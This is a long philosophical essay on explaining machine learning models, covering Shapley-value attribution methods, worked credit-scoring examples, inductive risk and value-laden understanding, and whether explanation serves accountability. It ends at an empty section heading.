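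Some researchers score attributions by how closely they meet the additive ideal. Hancox-Li and Kumar describe one such measure, called faithfulness, a term used here in a much narrower sense than the general one. It replaces sets of features with baseline values and correlates the resulting change in the output with the sum of those features' shares. No pair of shares can get a perfect score for the job-and-record model, because removing either feature lowers the output as much as removing both. A low score could mean that an attribution is poor, or only that the features' effects on the model's output are not additive.

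Supporters of SHAP often cite a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee state that only one additive method has local accuracy and two further properties, missingness and consistency. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets no credit. *Consistency* means that a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version with restricted forms of consistency and symmetry. Lundberg and Lee had thought the symmetry condition redundant. Such theorems show that anyone who wants these properties must use Shapley values, but they don't show why anyone should want the properties or whether they suit a given purpose.

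Hancox-Li and Kumar object to the axiomatic approach mainly because papers call a property "desirable" but rarely say for whom or for what. They do accept that axioms are useful. When an explanation looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the model or the method is responsible, and a proof about the method removes some of the doubt.

Part of their evidence needs care, however, because two different rules are called additivity. They cite game theorists who called some of Shapley's axioms "mathematically convenient" and not so innocent. According to the paper that Kumar co-wrote, "mathematically convenient" refers to the axiom that the values for the sum of two games must equal the sum of the values for each. The other rule is that shares add up to the whole. Merrick and Taly, in *The Explanation Game* (2019), call the first linearity and the second efficiency. The game theorists' doubts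 about linearity are not an argument against efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee do not list linearity among the conditions of their theorem.

A further gap, which matters more for accountability, is that the theorem applies only after somebody has decided how to calculate v(S), the expected output when we know only some of the features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, observe that researchers calculate v(S) in several ways, with very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

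### Two answers for one applicant

A model needs a value for every input, so to find its expected output when we know only some of a person's features, we have to fill in the rest. The *interventional* method draws the missing values from the whole population and ignores any connection with the known features. The *observational* method draws them from people who share the known features. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the interventional method "true to the model" and the observational method "true to the data".

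Suppose a bank's model gives a score of 10 to applicants with an income flag, for high income, and 0 to everyone else. The bank's records also contain a group flag, for members of some social group, but the model ignores it. Each flag applies to half of all applicants, and 90% of those with the group flag also have the income flag. We want to explain the score of an applicant who has both. The average score is 5 and hers is 10, so there are 5 points to share out.

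| What we know about her | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Income flag only | 10 | 10 |
| Group flag only | 5 | 9 |
| Both flags | 10 | 10 |

The methods differ only when we know the group flag and nothing else. The interventional method then draws her income flag from all applicants, half of whom have one, so the expected score is 5. The observational method draws it from applicants with the group flag, 90% of whom have one, so the expected score is 9.

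The Shapley value averages each flag's contribution over the two orders in which we could learn the flags. Under the interventional method, income raises the expected score from 5 to 10 in either order and group never changes it, so income gets 5 and group gets 0. Under the observational method, the order matters. If we learn income first, it adds 5 and group adds nothing. If we learn group first, it raises the expected score from 5 to 9, and income then adds 1. Income therefore gets (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 and group gets (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. Both pairs add up to 5, so we cannot use additivity to choose between them.

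An engineer who is debugging the model needs the interventional answer, which shows that the program does not use the group flag. She could delete the column or fill it with errors without changing any score. The observational answer might mislead her into searching the code for where it uses the flag.

Someone checking for discrimination may need to know whether an applicant's group is connected to her score, even though the model never reads the group flag. Only 10% of applicants without the group flag have the income flag, so their average score is 1, compared with 9 for applicants with the group flag. An applicant with neither flag scores 0, which is 5 below the overall average. The interventional method attributes the whole shortfall to income and none to group, while the observational method assigns −3 to income and −2 to group. The −2 is a sign of the connection between group and score.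 A bank that saw only the interventional method's zero for group might not investigate further.

The observational method also has a weakness as a check for discrimination. Suppose another bank's model reads the group flag and ignores income, which would be direct discrimination. For the applicant with both flags, the observational method would give 3 to group and 2 to income, not very different from the figures for the first bank. The interventional method would give 5 to group and 0 to income, which would make the discrimination clear. Both methods are therefore useful to someone checking for discrimination, the interventional one if she suspects that the bank used the group itself and the observational one if she suspects that it used something that goes with the group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its check for unequal treatment with both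 kinds of value, on four prediction tasks from US census data.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in American health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so it got no interventional credit, but it got some observational credit because it is correlated with the inputs. They noted that observational credit could help reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature its makers had left out, but that there are other ways to find inputs that stand in for such a feature, such as checking the correlations directly.

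Chen and colleagues then compared the interventional and observational methods on two tasks. For loans, they trained a model on data from an online lender and ranked each applicant's features with each method. They set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and measured how fast the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For cancer research, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and tested which method found more of the 40. The observational method found more. The model used only a few genes from each correlated group, so an explanation that was true to the model missed real causes. Chen and colleagues concluded that the right method depends on the application, but that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI.

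Hancox-Li and Kumar object to that last step and to the loan test behind it. Real applicants can rarely change one thing without changing others. For example, a woman who moves to a better-paid job also starts again at zero years with her employer. In their view, the test assumes that the model should be understood apart from the setting where people use it, which is a preference rather than a finding.

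The mathematics partly supports this view. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by the person's distance from the average, which is how much the prediction changes when she moves that feature to the average. The interventional ranking was therefore almost certain to do better in the experiment, and Chen and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. The experiment shows which method is better for people who can change their features as the test assumes.

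But the objection is not a reason for applicants to prefer the observational method, which can credit a feature even if changing it would make no difference. An applicant who cannot change one thing at a time needs to know what else will change when she acts. That depends on causes in her life, which neither method can identify from correlations in the bank's records.

### Choices that software makes for its users

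Programmers are taught to hide the workings of a program behind a simple interface, usually for good reasons. Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that doing so is not neutral when experts still disagree about those workings. Their example is a package that charts feature importance from a short command. The package's developer has already decided what the chart will measure, and the user may never learn that there was a decision.

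Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the observational average. Because that average is hard to compute, they allow an approximation that assumes the features are independent, which amounts to the interventional method. For the applicant with both flags, the definition gives 3 and 2 and the approximation gives 5 and 0, so an analyst who had read only the definition would misunderstand a chart made with the approximation.

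The scale of the chart is another hidden choice. Hancox-Li and Kumar note that SHAP shows its values for classifiers in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, rather than in probabilities. A feature that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to about 73%, but a probability of 95% only to about 98%. The shares add up in log-odds, not in the probabilities that most people have in mind. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite a user study in which many data scientists trusted such charts but could not describe them.

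The people a model affects have even less say. Hancox-Li and Kumar observe that the designers of these methods are unlikely to have lived like the people whose housing or health care an algorithm allocates. When researchers do test explanations on outsiders, they often recruit them through online survey sites and tell them little about what the predictions are for. In line with standpoint theory, Hancox-Li and Kumar expect the people affected to notice faults that designers overlook.

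*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that people with mainly technical backgrounds build most explanation methods and put their own assumptions into them. It compares four closely related techniques for explaining neural networks. One treats the explanation as already present in the model, another defines it as a sum of terms that approximates the output, and a third explains an input only by comparison with a reference point. These differences are substantive and a user could easily miss them, but they concern what an explanation is, and none of them obviously favours one social group over another.

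The claim about absent people is plausible but has little direct support. Hancox-Li and Kumar give no example of an attribution method that turned out differently because decision subjects helped design it. There is also a little evidence against the claim, since Chen and colleagues, who are computer scientists, noticed on their own that observational values could expose a hidden bias. However, they mentioned this only in passing and recommended the other method for most uses. People who had reason to fear that bias might have given this finding more weight.

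Hancox-Li and Kumar ask researchers to admit that their methods contain values. Other feminist writers on explainable AI, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), go further in *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI* and say which values the methods should contain, so that the social goal becomes part of the purpose of explaining. They want explanations to build "response-ability", the capacity of users to evaluate an AI system critically and respond to it. They want designers to ask whom an explanation is meant to benefit, who will be able to use it, and what it leaves unexplained. They also say that paying attention to inequality is not enough and that explainable AI should help reduce it. They leave open whether anyone can turn this approach into methods that carry over from one case to another, and whether a company working for profit would adopt it.

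In a paper on algorithmic bias that Klumbytė and colleagues summarise, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue that contributors from other disciplines and social groups bring interpretive resources and background assumptions that a technical team lacks, and that these help the team build better explanations and identify bias. This argument should appeal even to people who care only about knowledge, because it treats wider participation as a way to find out more, much as Harding did. A team that knew why the group flag and the income flag go together would be better at deciding whether the 2 points matter.

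### Whether values enter only with the question

Someone who thinks that epistemic and social goals have separate standards can accept nearly everything so far. The interventional and observational methods answer different questions. The interventional method calculates what the average score would be if the bank gave everyone the group flag and left their incomes alone, which is 5. The observational method calculates the average score of the applicants who have the flag, which is 9. A campaigner against the bank and the bank's lawyer would get the same two numbers. Their values may affect which question they ask, just as a health official's values may lead her to ask about salt in bread, but they don't affect whether the answer is true.

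This reply is powerful because it explains the whole dispute without attributing it to anyone's bias or error. It also applies to Breiman's problem. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) treats the loss of accuracy from shuffling a feature and the loss from excluding it as two different quantities. For one common measure of error, they coincide when the features are independent. They differ when the features are correlated, and which is preferable for a given scientific purpose "may be debatable".

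The reply even applies to research that calls Shapley values wrong. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. Under the paper's formal definition, a feature is relevant, roughly, if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features that guarantees the prediction. The proof shows that two definitions of importance can disagree, which is a useful warning to anyone who has treated a Shapley value as a test of relevance.

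Hancox-Li and Kumar's side has a good reply. The person who wants an explanation seldom asks either of the exact questions. She asks whether her group counted against her, which could mean "Did the model read the group flag?" or "Do people like me do worse under this model?" The software gives her a number before anybody has found out which she meant. Suppose the bank tells the applicant with neither flag that her group contributed nothing to her score. This is true of the model's calculation, but if she wanted to know how people like her fare, it misleads her and may discourage her from complaining. Choosing the question is therefore part of explaining, and whoever chose it may have had an interest in the outcome.

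The reply also works better for the averages than for the Shapley values built from them. The meaning of the 9 is easy to state, but the 2 is the average of 4 points in one order and 0 in the other, and it is hard to think of a question an applicant might ask that it would answer. *Feature Importance* makes the same complaint when it asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Counting both orders equally makes sense for dividing money among partners of equal standing, but features often don't have equal standing. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) considers the usual axioms often too restrictive for explaining models, and allows causes to come before their effects. If people belong to the group before they earn any income, only the order with group first counts, and the shares become 4 for group and 1 for income. This is the third pair of numbers for the same applicant and model, and each pair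 is correct by its own definition.

The phrase "true to the data" also doesn't specify which data to use. Suppose that at another bank half the applicants still had each flag, but only 60% of those with the group flag had the income flag. For the same model and the same applicant, the observational values would then be 4.5 for income and 0.5 for group. An auditor has to decide whether to use this bank's applicants, all the lenders' applicants, or everyone in the town, including people who never applied because they expected a refusal. She can reasonably consider what she is trying to protect people from when she decides.

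A defender of separate standards can reply that each of these choices is just another detail of the question. That reply is consistent, but once the question specifies the population, the order, the scale and the meaning of importance, most disputes about good explanations become disputes about the question, and the value-free standard covers only whether the answer was calculated correctly. Claims such as "best for most applications" are about which questions deserve an answer, so the accuracy of the answers cannot justify them.

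But the values that settle these details need not be social. The engineer wants working code and the cancer researcher wants the right genes, and each has a reason to choose one method over the other without thinking about justice or accountability. Most of Hancox-Li and Kumar's examples are of this kind, since a preference for unique solutions or convenient software is not a view about how people should treat one another. The discrimination case supports them best, because there the choice of method can decide whether a bank has to answer for a pattern in its lending. Even there they also need the value-free standard, because the auditor can confront the bank with an average of 9 for one group and 1 for the other only if the bank would get the same figures from the same records.

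## The view that social stakes decide how much must be understood

Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022) that non-epistemic values help to determine how much someone needs to find out about a model. These are moral, political or practical values, rather than values that bear on truth or understanding. Two people who ask the same question about a model and get the same correct answer can therefore still differ in how much more they need to know. She thinks these values affect how far a model's opacity is a problem even for someone whose only aim is to understand. If she is right, a bank's analysts have to consider what a mistake would do to applicants, as well as the model itself, to judge how well they must understand a credit model.

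### How much evidence is enough

Sullivan builds on an older dispute about the value-free ideal, under which scientists' values may influence what they study but not how they judge the evidence. Lacey follows this ideal when he asks scientists to accept a theory only for cognitive reasons, such as its fit with the evidence. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, describes three challenges to the ideal. One grew out of feminist criticism of science, and another is based on doubt that anyone can tell epistemic values from other values. Sullivan takes up the third, which disputes the ideal itself and starts from the risk of error.

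Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave this challenge its classic form. He argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but could be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought the usual arguments against value-free science were weak. For example, a defender of the ideal can agree that scientists choose their topics for all kinds of reasons, but reply that the choice comes before the science starts.

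The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Science and Human Values* (1960), used the term "inductive risk" for the danger that a hypothesis we accept will turn out to be wrong. He listed four possible outcomes: we can accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. Suppose that the two correct outcomes cost nothing, that accepting a false hypothesis costs A, and that rejecting a true one costs R. If the hypothesis has a probability of p, the expected cost of accepting it is (1 − p) × A and the expected cost of rejecting it is p × R. Accepting it is cheaper when

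p > A / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for the buckles, any probability above 50% is enough to accept the hypothesis. If passing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the probability must be above 99.9%. A chemist who is 95% sure of each hypothesis should then accept the one about the buckles and reject the one about the drug, although her evidence for both is equally strong.

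Hempel distinguished rules of confirmation, which specify how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, from rules of acceptance, which specify how strong that support must be for us to accept it. He thought that only rules of acceptance presuppose values. If a physicist argued for a radiation belt around the earth by adding that it is good to know the truth, that would add nothing to the evidence. In pure research, where nobody plans to act on the result, he thought the relevant goal was a reliable, extensive and well-organised body of knowledge. Ethics therefore enters the argument most clearly when people will act on a hypothesis.

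Douglas has since extended the argument to earlier steps of research, including the choice of methods and the classification of data, with examples from studies of toxic chemicals called dioxins. Someone judging whether a borderline tissue sample shows a tumour can lean towards false alarms or missed cancers, and this will affect every figure researchers later calculate from the samples.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

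Sullivan applies the argument to when researchers accept that a model can teach them about the world. She thinks opacity itself is seldom the main obstacle. People can learn from a model without following its inner workings if they know roughly which features it relies on and have independent evidence that those features matter. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", because it concerns the link between the model and what it is supposed to represent.

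A related paper, Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, compares two neural networks trained in much the same way. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and the other tries to tell from photographs of faces whether people are gay. They are about equally opaque. But doctors have good evidence that how a mole looks indicates whether it is cancerous, while the claim that facial structure reveals sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Sullivan concludes that the mole model gives us more understanding, and that opacity cannot explain the difference.

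Her main medical example has high link uncertainty. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and let the others recover at home. An opaque neural network made the most accurate predictions. A readable, rule-based model trained on the same records contained the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. This was true of the patients in the records, because hospitals had sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers had assumed that patients who were very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home, which was dangerously wrong for patients with asthma. They inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and did not put the network into use.

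Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of patients with asthma died when treated in intensive care, that 20% of patients with asthma would have died at home, and that 8% of other patients died. A model that gave a risk of 3% for asthma would match the records but understate the risk of sending those patients home, which is what the hospital needs to know. A complete list of the model's weights would not reveal this mistake, but a sentence explaining that the hospital treated patients with asthma in intensive care would.

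This is good evidence that link uncertainty matters but weaker evidence about stakes, since the model would have misrepresented the risk of staying at home even if nobody had planned to act on its predictions. The stakes explain why the researchers had to look for the fault. They found it because one of the models was readable, which suggests that a model's inner workings matter somewhat more than Sullivan allows.

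The face model supports Sullivan's view better, because there she holds the research question fixed. Its makers wanted evidence for a theory that hormones influence sexual orientation. Sullivan argues that they need stronger evidence than they would for a competing theory that did not read people's nature from their faces. People have used theories that do so to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people still suffer discrimination in much of the world.

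The makers must also check more carefully that any what-if statement they extract from the model is faithful to how it works. If a reliable method of checking needs far more computing power than a less reliable one, they should still use it, although they need not do so for a model that reads handwritten numbers. When they examined the model with maps that highlight the influential parts of an image, they found that it relied heavily on makeup and hairstyles. Here Sullivan goes beyond the claim that values help us choose a question. On her view, two teams could ask questions of the same form and need different amounts of evidence because a wrong answer would have different consequences.

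### A judge and a doctor who both cite a postcode

Once people have accepted a model, they use it to explain decisions. Sullivan notes that some explanations have purposes unrelated to knowledge. An online shop that tells a customer what other buyers chose may only want to sell more, and it can measure whether the message increases sales without checking whether it is true. Explanations of this kind can be given even when the model is opaque. More controversially, Sullivan claims that values also affect explanations meant to help someone understand.

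Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. American courts have used it in sentencing and parole decisions. Its maker keeps the algorithm secret, and critics have accused the tool of racial bias and of using features such as postcodes. Sullivan imagines another tool, HRisk+, that estimates the risk of certain cancers and helps doctors choose patients for screening or medical trials. It is equally secret and opaque, and also uses postcodes. In her example, people from one district are more likely to be arrested because of how the police work there, and more likely to develop cancer because the district contains an old toxic waste site.

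A doctor can explain an offer of extra screening by saying that cancer rates are higher in the patient's district. But a judge who refuses parole because people from the prisoner's district reoffend more often has not explained the decision satisfactorily, even if the statistic is correct. The prisoner can object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do. Similarly, a doctor might reasonably choose a treatment because it worked for the patient's identical twin, but a judge should not sentence someone for something their twin did. Sullivan concludes that the judge has to connect the statistics with something morally relevant about the prisoner, and that the two cases therefore require different amounts of detail about the model.

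Most readers will probably share her intuition, but two other differences could produce it. One is that the prisoner wants a justification as well as an explanation. The postcode explains his high score just as well as it explains the patient's, but it does not justify keeping him in prison. Someone who thinks the goals are separate would say that the prisoner made two requests and the judge met only one.

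The other difference is factual. In Sullivan's example, the police produce part of the arrest rate, so arrests are a poor guide to crime, whereas the waste site does cause cancer. The judge's statistic has the higher link uncertainty, and even someone who cared only about the truth would want more evidence before relying on it.

Sullivan could reply that values still determine which details the judge must include. White patients have a higher risk of melanoma, so a doctor may be right to consider race. American law forbids judges to base sentences on race, so the prisoner needs to know whether his postcode is a proxy for his race. This is a fair point, but it concerns which facts he needs rather than how well he must understand them.

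### Zoe and Thijs look for a flat

The last stage of Sullivan's argument is about when to say that someone understands something. Many philosophers hold that a person understands something better the more what-if questions she can answer about it. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, but we also say that people simply do or do not understand, which suggests a minimum. Knowing that faulty wiring caused a house fire might be enough for a neighbour, but the fire marshal who investigates it should also be able to say why the wiring was faulty.

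Some philosophers think that the stakes affect whether a person knows something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Someone who must get to a meeting on time may need more evidence to know when her train leaves than someone who has nowhere to be. Sullivan suggests that understanding works in the same way. A reader can understand why a news site recommended an article without knowing much about how the site groups its users. Someone who chooses a doctor through a similar system would need to answer more what-if questions to understand its recommendation, because a bad one could be fatal.

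Personal circumstances can matter too. Zoe and Thijs use the same housing website, which recommends flats that "users like you" have viewed. Thijs does not need a flat for at least six months and belongs to no group that such systems tend to disadvantage. Zoe needs one quickly, and she knows that recommendation systems can discriminate by race, gender or nationality. Sullivan thinks Zoe must find out what "like you" means to understand her recommendations. The site may have matched her with people who want a home office and a playroom, or it may be hiding certain neighbourhoods from her because of the country she comes from.

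### Explanations that go beyond the model

Kasirzadeh reaches a similar conclusion from the variety of explanations that one decision, such as rejecting a job candidate, can have. Her framework connects six kinds of explanation (reasons), the assumptions behind them (values) and the people who need to assess them (stakeholders).

| Kind of explanation | What it could tell Nora | What someone has to judge |
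|---|---|---|
| Representational | Why the company described her by these measurements | Which qualities matter, and whether anyone can measure them |
| Training data | How the choice of past cases affected her result | Whose records to include, and which errors are worse |
| Mathematical | How the loss function and learning method affected her result | Whether statistical reasoning should decide who gets a job |
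| Correlational | Which of her features go together with rejection | Whether the correlation is being mistaken for a cause |
| Causal | Which of her features made a difference | Whether it makes sense to imagine changing her ethnicity |
| Example-based | How she compares with a similar candidate who got the job | Whom to compare her with |

Kasirzadeh does not ask for all six in every case. A program that sorts dog photographs by breed for fun needs little explanation, but a hiring system may need a lot. She also wants the stakeholders to include ethicists, social scientists and other critics who will question the assumptions in the last column.

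One of Kasirzadeh's examples seems to combine a judgement about the model's reason with a judgement about the explanation. Suppose the model rejected Nora because she is a woman. Kasirzadeh says this would not be a good explanation, even if it were true and Nora could understand it, because the model should not have used her gender. Gender would be a bad reason for rejecting Nora, but the explanation would serve her well because it would tell her what had happened and give her grounds for a complaint.

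In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) add what they call socio-structural explanations, which cite the society around a model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, where a teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Her exam was original and thoughtful, but that does not fully explain her grade, because several students could have written such exams. She got the A because her exam was the best and the teacher's rule allowed only one A.

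Their main example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate extra care. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients because it used the cost of care as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because Black patients had worse access to care. If a White patient's care cost $10,000 a year, an equally sick Black patient's cost $8,200, and the hospital offered extra help to anyone above $9,000, only the White patient would get it. Feature attribution could show that costs drove the scores, but not why the Black patient's costs were lower.

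Using spending to measure illness resembles the mistake in the pneumonia project, where survival in hospital was a poor measure of the risk at home. In both cases, the missing information was how institutions had treated people. Someone with no interest in justice would still need that information to interpret the model correctly, so an explanation can refer to social structures without depending on social values.

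Values are more likely to affect how far back the explanation goes: whether it stops at costs or continues to access to care and then to the history of American health care. Smart and Kasirzadeh recommend explanations that reach into this history, especially for high-stakes decisions. They accept that these explanations are not always useful and that many engineers lack the training or time to produce them.

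### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Three years after Rudner's paper, Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses at all. We need to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus if it is meant for children than if it is meant for animals. Scientists can't foresee every use of a hypothesis, so no single threshold for accepting it will suit all its uses. Jeffrey thought they should report how probable the hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. The pneumonia researchers, for example, could have told the hospital how likely it was that patients with asthma would be safe at home, without deciding whether that was likely enough.

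Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%. This reply seems inadequate. A person can be 60% confident that it will rain without first testing a claim about her own confidence, and if assigning a probability always required accepting a further hypothesis about that probability, the process would never end.

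Scientists who can't justify a precise probability can also hedge by giving a range or saying what follows if a certain assumption is true. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance, for example, lets its authors state only an order of magnitude when the evidence does not support a range. A claim can be so cautious that the evidence for it is strong enough whatever the stakes.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with Rudner's critics about his argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns how advisers have to communicate. An adviser who is 88% sure of something might have to call it either "likely", for anything up to 85%, or "very likely", for 90% and above. Neither label fits, so the adviser has reason to consider which misunderstanding would do more harm.

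Explanations for decision subjects usually leave even less room for hedging. When a bank writes to a refused applicant that the main reasons were her missed payment and short credit history, it gives no probabilities, and somebody has to decide that the evidence is good enough to support this claim. Jeffrey's proposal works better for researchers writing for one another, or for an auditor who can interpret a range, than for the applicant.

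### Trade-offs that may be avoidable

Philosophers who apply inductive risk to machine learning often say that designers face trade-offs that only value judgements can settle. The usual example is accuracy against interpretability. If the most accurate models are opaque and the readable ones make more mistakes, a hospital has to weigh wrong diagnoses against diagnoses that doctors can't check. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that purely epistemic considerations can sometimes settle the matter. In their analysis, a trade-off requires two aims that nobody can satisfy at once and a hard choice between them, in which each option is better in some respects.

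Sometimes the aims do not conflict. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin found that three rules using only a person's age and number of past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, and proposed replacing it with them. Such simple models tend to do well on tables of meaningful features, but not on images. For mammograms, a team that included Rudin built a neural network that compares parts of each image with typical examples. Doctors can follow the comparison, and the network is nearly as accurate as the best models.

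In other cases, Grote and Buchholz think accuracy clearly matters more than readability. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures, and researchers treat its predictions as hypotheses to check by experiment. Grote and Buchholz also point out that nobody has proved that a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists.

They do not claim that machine learning is free of values, and they set aside foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many different tasks. Within those limits, they give good reasons to check whether a trade-off is real before appealing to ethics. These reasons count less against Sullivan's argument than against the claim that designers can never avoid such choices. A court that used Rudin's three rules would know exactly how the model reached its output, but it would still have to decide whether a person's age and record were good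 enough evidence to keep him in prison.

### Needing to understand more

Sullivan's conclusion about Zoe and Thijs is harder to defend. Suppose they know the same facts about the website and would make the same predictions about what it would show a user with a different income or nationality. On Sullivan's view, Thijs may understand his recommendations while Zoe does not understand hers. If a friend then offered Zoe a room and she no longer needed a flat, she might come to understand the website without learning anything about it. It seems more natural to say that they understand it equally well but Zoe needs to understand it better. Hempel's distinction favours this reading, since the stakes affect how much support we require, not how much we have.

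Sullivan can accept part of this objection. She distinguishes the degree of someone's understanding from the minimum that counts as full understanding, and her view requires only the minimum to depend on the stakes. In practice, people often care about the minimum. A regulator who requires companies to understand their models has to specify how well, and could reasonably ask for more from a mortgage lender than from a shop that recommends shoes.

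Even the degree of understanding is hard to measure without deciding which questions count. Suppose Thijs could answer twenty what-if questions about home offices and playrooms, while Zoe could answer five about nationality and neighbourhoods. By a simple count, Thijs would understand the website four times as well. A sensible measure would have to give some questions more weight, and the weights may reflect what people care about. But once we fix the weights, Zoe's deadline has no further effect on her score.

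The argument therefore challenges the claim that the goals have separate standards, but only when judging whether an explanation is good enough. It does not make the truth of an answer or an explanation's faithfulness to the model depend on the stakes. The stakes are also not always social. Zoe's deadline is practical, whereas her worry about discrimination concerns how other people treat her.

Sullivan's examples also leave the goals separate in meaning, because she can say what it would take for Zoe to understand the website without mentioning anyone's duty to answer for it. In practice, too, one goal can be met without the other. The website could answer every question Zoe has, including the ones about her nationality, and its owners might still never face consequences for the flats it did not show her.

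## The view that the goals are distinct and need different tools

A company could explain every recommendation its website makes and never be held accountable for any of them, so better explanations may be the wrong remedy for a lack of accountability. Several philosophers and lawyers draw roughly this conclusion. They think people who want a bank to defend or correct a decision should ask for a justification, a test of the results or an appeal. They disagree about what explanations are good for, so an objection to one of their arguments often doesn't affect the others.

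### Defending a decision without explaining the model

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that the right that matters to people affected by automated decisions is a right to a justification, not to an explanation. They rely on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. Their example is John, who gives blood because he thinks he has an infection and knows that the blood service will test for it. This motivating reason explains why he gives blood, but it is not a good normative reason, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

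They think that popular explanation methods are supposed to supply motivating reasons but don't. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear formula that gives the same answer as an opaque model in a single case. If a bank refuses Steve a loan, he learns the weights in that formula, perhaps for his income and his debts. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* compares such partial views to a snapshot of a flat patch that is really part of a mountain. Partial views make it hard to guarantee what process a model followed, especially in adversarial settings. A dispute between a bank and an applicant is such a setting, because the bank has an interest in choosing the partial view that makes it look best.

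Justifying a decision is different from explaining how a model produced it. Babic and colleagues imagine that a model has placed Tom low in the queue for a kidney. A list of the inputs that lowered his position would not show that the position was fair. The hospital would have to discuss how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether the queue respects commitments such as never taking race into account. In an extreme version of the case, White patients aged 51 to 60 and in poor health fill the first 50 places, and Black patients aged 21 to 30 and in good health fill the last 50. Tom is Black and is 57th. The queue itself gives people reason to doubt that the hospital could justify it, even if they don't know how the model works.

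The hospital could try to justify its decisions by saying that a coin toss decided who got each place. Babic and colleagues think that a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not for organs in ordinary circumstances. They leave open whether a justification should concern the procedure, the results or both. But the hospital would then have to prove that the system did toss coins, which is a fact about how the system works.

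Babic and colleagues also point out that people trust many things they do not understand. Doctors have used paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, and they trust it because of trials and the agencies that review them. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, answers a similar argument by the philosopher Alex London, who used aspirin and lithium as examples. He argues that a doctor who cannot explain how a drug works can still explain why she chose it, for instance because it helped patients with similar symptoms, and that a model that makes decisions is comparable to the doctor rather than the drug. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but the doctor's explanation would fit Babic and colleagues' view well, because she cites evidence that the treatment works without describing what went on in her brain.

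Defenders of this view prefer a comparison with the law. When an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's decision, it asks whether the judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, but not what really moved the judge, even if it suspects that the judge, a former prosecutor, tends to favour the police. A bank could similarly defend refusing a loan by saying that it lends only when the estimated risk of default is below a certain level, that its estimates have proved accurate, and that this is a reasonable way to run a bank.

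Babic and colleagues say in a note that evidence that the judge took a bribe would be relevant. This exception matters more than they suggest. A bribe need not make the written reasons any worse, but the losing side was entitled to a judge who decided on proper grounds. An applicant whom a bank refused because of her race has much the same complaint, even if her low income would also have justified a refusal. Discrimination is one of people's main fears about these models, so cases where the real reason matters are probably not rare.

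Another of their examples is a simple, transparent rule for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but slightly reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. The example does show that understanding is not sufficient for trust, because people who understood this rule would trust it less. But they would be right to trust it less, and they would know this only because they could read the rule. A check of the results by race, age and sex could easily miss the flaw. An explanation can therefore help people recognize an unjustifiable decision, even though it does not justify the decisions it explains.

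### Whether explanation methods have any ethical use

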